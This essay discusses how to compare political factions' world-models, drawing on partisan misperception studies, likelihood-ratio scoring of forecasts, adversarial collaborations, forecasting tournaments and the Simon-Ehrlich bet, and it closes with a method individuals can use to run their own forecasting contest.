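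The ideological Turing test shows whether people understand the views they disagree with. Passing it may also be a sign of objectivity, as Caplan thinks, but someone who has given up astrology can probably imitate an astrologer very well, and that is no reason to trust their forecast of unemployment. A fair comparison still has to score people's accuracy about everything else.

### What partisans believe about each other

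What opponents think is a matter of fact, so beliefs about it are part of a world-model. Some recent studies have found that Democrats make larger mistakes about Republicans than Republicans make about Democrats. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, asked 500 partisans how much they cared about the environmental effects of what they bought, and how a typical member of the other party would answer. Democrats underestimated Republicans' concern by 1.49 standard deviations, while Republicans misjudged Democrats' concern by 0.24. The average Republican moderately favoured green products, but the average Democrat thought Republicans were against them.

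Partisans also greatly overestimate the other party's support for political violence. In *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (Markant, Sah and colleagues, 2025), 483 partisans predicted how strongly the other party supported various violent acts, on a scale from 0 to 100. Democrats overestimated this support by 40.5 points on average, and Republicans by 24.9. For undemocratic practices, Democrats overestimated support by 45.9 points and Republicans by 32.4.

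These errors may come partly from the scale. Real support was close to zero, so nearly any mistake had to be an overestimate, and a participant who had no idea and chose the midpoint would have seemed to think very badly of the other party. Markant and colleagues also compared predictions made in March 2025 with a survey from June 2022, and opinions may have changed in between. Some participants may simply have used the scale to show what they thought of their opponents.

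Partisans look much better informed in *Experimental Measurement of Misperception in Political Beliefs* (Carlson and Hill, 2021). The researchers asked each participant how likely it was that each of four real respondents to a national election survey had voted for Donald Trump in 2016. Participants learned one fact at a time about the person, such as their race or party, and could revise their estimate after each. According to the researchers' summary, *How Accurate Are Beliefs About the Politics of Others?*, participants' perceptions were off by less than five percentage points on average. They overestimated support for Trump by 2.3 points. Trump voters were biased by 8.6 points towards thinking that others had voted as they did, compared with 3.5 points for Clinton voters.

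Paying people for accuracy doesn't explain much of the difference between these studies. Carlson and Hill paid a random part of their sample, and those people did only somewhat better than the rest. The subject probably matters more. Election results are widely reported, and a person's party strongly predicts their vote, whereas few people have ever seen figures on support for political violence. Large errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average, so a small average bias doesn't show that each guess was close.

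Nobody knows how accurately people would guess their opponents' opinions on a fair sample of questions. Experimental History suggests that researchers usually ask about the opinions on which they expect striking mistakes, and that someone looking for accurate guesses could fill just as many papers with them. The results so far don't show that one party generally understands the other better, but they give both parties a reason to ask their opponents what probabilities they assign instead of guessing.

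### What twenty answers can show

Suppose the contest had 20 questions, and one side gave every event a 70% chance while the other gave every event 30%. Brier scores will show which side was more accurate, and the likelihood ratio will show how far the result should change an onlooker's mind. This ratio is the probability that the first side gave to the full set of outcomes, divided by the probability that the second side gave to the same set.

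Each event that happens multiplies the ratio by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 7/3, and each one that fails to happen divides it by the same number. If the questions are independent and k of the 20 events happen, the ratio is

(7/3)ᵏ ÷ (7/3)²⁰⁻ᵏ = (7/3)²ᵏ⁻²⁰.

If 14 events happen, this is (7/3)⁸, so the evidence favours the first side by about 880 to 1. If 11 happen, it is (7/3)², or about 5 to 1. If ten happen, the contest is a draw. (The natural logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two sides' total logarithmic scores, so this is a familiar rule in another form.)

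An onlooker multiplies these odds by the odds they started with. Someone who gave the first side's probabilities only a 1% chance of being right should be about 90% sure of them if 14 of the events happen, but only 5% sure if 11 do. If one side's probabilities are right, that side will finish ahead in about 95% of such contests. So few questions can be enough because the two sides disagree widely. Had they said 55% and 45%, the same 14 events would have favoured the first side by only 5 to 1.

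The ratio compares only the two sides, and both may be wrong. If 11 of the 20 events happen, a forecaster who said 50% every time beats the winning side by about 2.5 to 1 and the losing side by 13 to 1. Anyone who has considered that 50% forecast should trust neither side's probabilities.

The evidence is much weaker when the questions depend on one another. Suppose the 20 questions come in ten pairs, and both questions in a pair always have the same answer. Fourteen events then count as only seven out of ten, and the correct ratio is (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. With the correlation of 0.1 used earlier for election forecasts, 20 questions provide about as much evidence as seven independent ones. The 880 to 1 ratio then falls to roughly 10 to 1, and the 5 to 1 ratio to less than 2 to 1.

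Organisers can reduce the problem by choosing questions about different countries and subjects. They can also settle the questions one at a time and let both sides revise their remaining forecasts after each answer. If a recession spoils one side's first few forecasts, that side can account for it in the rest, so multiplying the revised probabilities no longer counts the same surprise many times. But both sides will learn from the same news, so their later forecasts may have little to do with the beliefs they started with.

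### Adversarial collaborations and tournaments

Scientists sometimes settle disputes in a similar way, through adversarial collaboration. Researchers who disagree plan a study together, agree on what would count against each view, and publish the result jointly. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who promoted the method, used it to resolve a dispute of his own. In 2010 he had found that people's day-to-day happiness stopped rising once their income reached about $75,000, but Matthew Killingsworth later found that it kept rising. The two reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. *Income and Emotional Well-Being: A Conflict Resolved* (2023) reported that happiness kept rising with income for most people but levelled off among an unhappy minority.

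In another collaboration published in 2023, Stephen Ceci, Shulamit Kahn and Wendy Williams, who had disagreed about sexism in academic science, reviewed the evidence together. They concluded that women on the tenure track did as well as men in winning grants and publishing papers, and had an advantage in hiring, but faced bias in teaching ratings and pay. Their disagreement was closer to a partisan dispute, and the evidence did not fully support either of the usual positions. Each of these projects covered only one subject, however, and scholars who agree to work with a critic are probably easier to persuade than most partisans.

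Philip Tetlock has proposed a method closer to a contest between factions. In *Bringing Probability Judgments into Policy Debates via Forecasting Tournaments* (2017), he, Mellers and Peter Scoblic suggested that tournaments could help settle policy disputes and make them less polarized. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner recommended breaking a large question that nobody can score into small ones that bear on it. Supporters and critics of a nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, could forecast what inspectors will report, how much oil the country will export, and whether its neighbours will start nuclear programmes. In the large tournaments so far, people have mostly competed as individuals or in mixed teams, so the results don't compare policy camps.

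### The bet on five metals

The best-known public contest between two worldviews had only one question. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) explains that the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968), expected a growing population to use up the planet's resources and drive up their prices. The economist Julian Simon thought that people would find new supplies and substitutes. In 1980 Simon let Ehrlich choose any raw materials, and Ehrlich and two colleagues picked $1,000 worth of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the price rose faster than inflation over the next ten years, and Ehrlich would pay it if the price rose more slowly or fell. Ehrlich lost, and in 1990 he sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

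Many people took Ehrlich's loss as proof that scarcity was not a serious problem. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) tested that by calculating who would have won the same bet in every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of these 98 bets, and 59% of bets lasting 25 years instead. The decade he bet on was among the 15 worst for him.

This doesn't show that Ehrlich was right either. The 98 periods overlap heavily (1950–60 and 1951–61 share nine years, for example), so they contain only about ten separate decades. According to an earlier count that Kiel and colleagues quote, Simon would have won five of the twentieth century's ten decades, as well as a single bet on the whole century. Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, finds that Simon would have been ahead for the first 99 years of a bet made in 1900. By 2024, however,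 only copper and nickel were cheaper than in 1900, which Kirchner attributes largely to China's growth in the 2000s and the war in Ukraine.

Wars and recessions move metal prices whether or not the metals are running out, so one decade of prices was a weak test. Suppose Simon's view implied a 70% chance that he would win, and Ehrlich's implied a 30% chance of the same result. An onlooker who was 50% sure of Simon's view before the bet should then have been 70% sure after Simon won.

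In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon 15 new bets, and he refused them all. He said it was like predicting that athletes would do better at the next Olympics and being offered a bet on the condition of the track. He wanted to bet on measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy and food supply. In *Care to Wager Again?* (2021), Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak worked out who would have won. Caplan reports their results in Bet On It's *Truth Serum*. Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 of their 15 bets by 2004 and Simon one, with three unclear. On the measures Simon preferred, he would have won every bet except one on skin cancer.

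Ehrlich and Schneider could expect to win some of their bets even if Simon's worldview was correct. One of the 15 bets concerned firewood, and another concerned the income gap between the richest and poorest tenth of humanity. Caplan points out that rich people burn almost no firewood, and that an optimist would also expect the richest to pull ahead. If both sides had first written down a probability for every proposed measure, they could have dropped the ones they agreed on. Caplan still sees a benefit in the offer, because the prospect of losing money seems to have made Ehrlich's predictions much milder than those in his books.

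### Why contests are rare

Well-known advocates have little to gain from a contest, because their audience already believes them and could stop if they lost publicly. One of Caplan's readers thought the hardest part of his chat-room test would be finding a dozen eminent economists willing to risk embarrassment in a setting where their titles counted for nothing. Refusing carries little risk, since few readers stop trusting a commentator for declining a bet. Some people also object to the whole idea. Bet On It's *Is Ehrlich the Least Hansonian Thinker Ever?* quotes Ehrlich and his wife calling betting "a poor way to settle disputes", though he had taken part in one bet and proposed 15 more.

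It can also be reasonable to refuse a bet, because an opponent who is eager to bet may know something you don't. Economists call this problem adverse selection, and Ali and Mihm (2023) give taking a bet as one example. Suppose you are 60% sure that a bill will pass, and an opponent offers you an even bet that it won't. If opponents always make such offers when the bill is going to fail, but only 30% of the time when it is going to pass, the offer should lower your confidence to 31%. You would then be right to decline, even though you believed your original estimate. Private probabilities avoid this problem because both sides commit to their estimates before seeing the other's.

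Contests are also slow and laborious. Simon and Ehrlich waited ten years for one answer and never agreed on the terms of a second bet. Researchers who could organise something better often aim instead to make partisans dislike each other less, and finding out that one side had the better world-model might not help with that. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025), for instance, turned Caplan's test into a debating and writing game meant to reduce this dislike.

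### A version for one person

Anyone can run a small contest against their opponents by writing down 20 questions, on as many different subjects as possible, that official figures or news reports will answer within a year. The writer words each question so that "yes" would please their own side, and includes some to which they expect the answer to be "no". They then give each question a probability, note which source will settle it, and put the list away.

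The next step is to find someone on the other side and ask for their probabilities before showing them yours. Making up their answers is quicker but can easily mislead you. If you say 70% for every event, assume your opponent would say 30%, and 11 of the 20 events happen, you will think you have won by 5 to 1. But if your opponent would really have said 50%, you have lost by about 2.5 to 1. If you don't know any opponents, you could try asking a chatbot to answer as one. In a study by Lira Luttges and colleagues, a chatbot playing a Republican gave more extreme answers than real Republicans did, but its answers were still closer to theirs than the average Democrat's guess.

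Once the outcomes are known, each side can compare its Brier score with its opponent's and with the score from answering 50% every time. It can also compare its average probability with the share of events that happened. If every "yes" would have pleased that side, an average well above that share is a sign of wishful thinking. For example, if a side averaged 70% on 20 questions and only ten of the events happened, bad luck would be a weak explanation. With independent questions and accurate probabilities of 70%, ten or fewer events would happen only about 5% of the time.
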